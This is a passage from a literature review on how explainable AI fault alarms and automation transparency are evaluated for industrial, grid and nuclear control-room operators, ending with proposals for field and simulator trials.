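Much of the work on maintenance lacks measures of this kind. Cummins (2026), in *The impacts of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on predictive maintenance Tasks*, describes an experiment in which participants fixed faults in a simulation and reported their confidence and satisfaction with the system after each one. Such ratings matter for adoption, but on their own they could not distinguish explanation A from explanation B.

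Research on electricity grids has gone further in choosing what to measure. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) studied software that advises grid operators how to prepare for the loss of a line or generator, which is a control task rather than fault prediction. Their method records the time taken, the number and size of the operator's interventions, and how far the grid remains outside its limits afterwards. It also uses questionnaires on trust and workload, and a chest-worn monitor to record the intervals between heartbeats, which tend to vary less under mental strain. The measure of the grid's condition is especially useful because it can show a good outcome whether the operator followed or rejected the advice. The team tried the method on one pilot participant, which is enough to find problems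 with the procedure but not to estimate the effect of the advice.

### Showing operators how automation works

The problem is broader in nuclear control rooms, because operators there supervise automation that acts as well as advises. Human-factors researchers use "transparency" for the principle that operators should be able to see what automation is doing, what it is for and how well it is working. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed the evidence on transparency for the Idaho laboratory. Two of the three had already argued in a 2019 paper that transparency can benefit human performance.

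They concentrated on the most developed model of transparency, which came from US military research, and found mixed results:

- Task performance sometimes improved as the model predicted and sometimes did not.
- Most effects on workload were weak or not statistically significant, with large effects on only some aspects of it.
- Trust rose clearly in some experiments, but in others only in part of the data.
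- Effects on operators' awareness of the situation were small or absent.

These experiments mostly concerned decision aids for military tasks, such as supervising robots. Skraaning and colleagues also found that designers had interpreted the model inconsistently, putting the same information at different levels of transparency. If performance didn't improve, it could therefore be because transparency doesn't help or because a particular screen was badly designed. The same ambiguity affects any comparison of explained and unexplained fault alarms, because a SHAP chart, a plain sentence and a graph of expected readings are very different explanations.

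The opposite approach is to let automation work unseen in the background, which frees the operator's attention as long as nothing goes wrong. Skraaning and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Boeing 737 MAX accidents; the aircraft's designers had intended one automatic flight-control function to be invisible to pilots. A fault predictor that only advises can't endanger a plant by controlling it, but staff who don't know that it has stopped receiving valid data could take a lack of warnings to mean that the equipment is healthy.

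The South Korean study *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) bases the contents of a control-room display on the mistakes operators might make at each stage of an abnormal event. Operators might miss an important alarm among many others, so the display checks whether the plant meets the conditions for starting a particular emergency-avoidance procedure. They might confuse one cause with another, so it gives candidate diagnoses with reasons. They might also misjudge timing, so it estimates the time left before the reactor trips.

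The design always shows the top diagnosis and the procedure's entry conditions. It shows alternative diagnoses, their confidence levels and each variable's contribution only when the operator asks for them. At Boxberg, by contrast, operators rated the sensor contributions as the most useful part of the display. The difference may be due to the task. Someone deciding where to send a colleague wants the name of a sensor. Someone choosing between procedures before a reactor trip needs to know whether the conditions for one of them are met, and can check those conditions against instruments.

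Cho and Lee only designed and built the display, so nobody knows yet whether it prevents the mistakes they list. Researchers could test each pairing of a mistake with a piece of information. For example, they could give crews a failed sensor in a simulator and compare how often the crews start the wrong procedure with and without the display's check on instrument readings. Hiding the alternative diagnoses by default is worth testing separately. It reduces clutter, but an operator who never opens the list will see only one diagnosis, and Cho and Lee included the alternatives because symptoms of different events overlap.

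### Evidence from systems in service

A plant that has used explained alarms for several years could in principle supply the evidence that the interviews and surveys lack, but the published accounts of the systems in this section stop before that stage. LEAG staff co-wrote the Boxberg study, but Dix and colleagues left the technical problems of connecting the dashboard to a live plant for later. Salem's owner helped develop the pump software, now called VIPER. Idaho National Laboratory offers it for licence, and the laboratory's *VIPER* page describes its functions and possible uses in nuclear plants but gives no results from one. Walker and colleagues report growing interest from nuclear operators, which indicates demand but not performance. Owners may have better records that they have not made public.

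Comparing those records from before and after a plant installed a fault predictor with explanations wouldn't show whether the explanations had reduced breakdowns. If breakdowns fell by a third, the cause might be the alarms alone, the new sensors, or the attention that managers gave to maintenance during the project.

The plant could separate them by showing every alarm as usual but withholding the explanation for a random half. This would add little risk on equipment such as a circulating-water pump, which existing trips would still protect. The obstacle is the number of faults required. If explanations raised the share of true alarms acted on from 70% to 90%, the plant would need about 62 true alarms in each half, or 124 independent faults in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. That is nearly three times as many faults as the CARE wind-turbine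 collection contains.

Studies using recorded faults are quicker because many people can judge the same fault. Twelve operators who each assessed ten past faults and ten false alarms would produce 240 decisions in a few days of simulator time. These decisions would not be fully independent, so the analysis would have to account for differences in how hard the cases are and how cautious the operators are. For each case, researchers could show the explanation to only half of the operators. They should also include some cases in which the alarm is right but the explanation names the wrong sensor, since a technician sent to the wrong part may find nothing and dismiss a true alarm.
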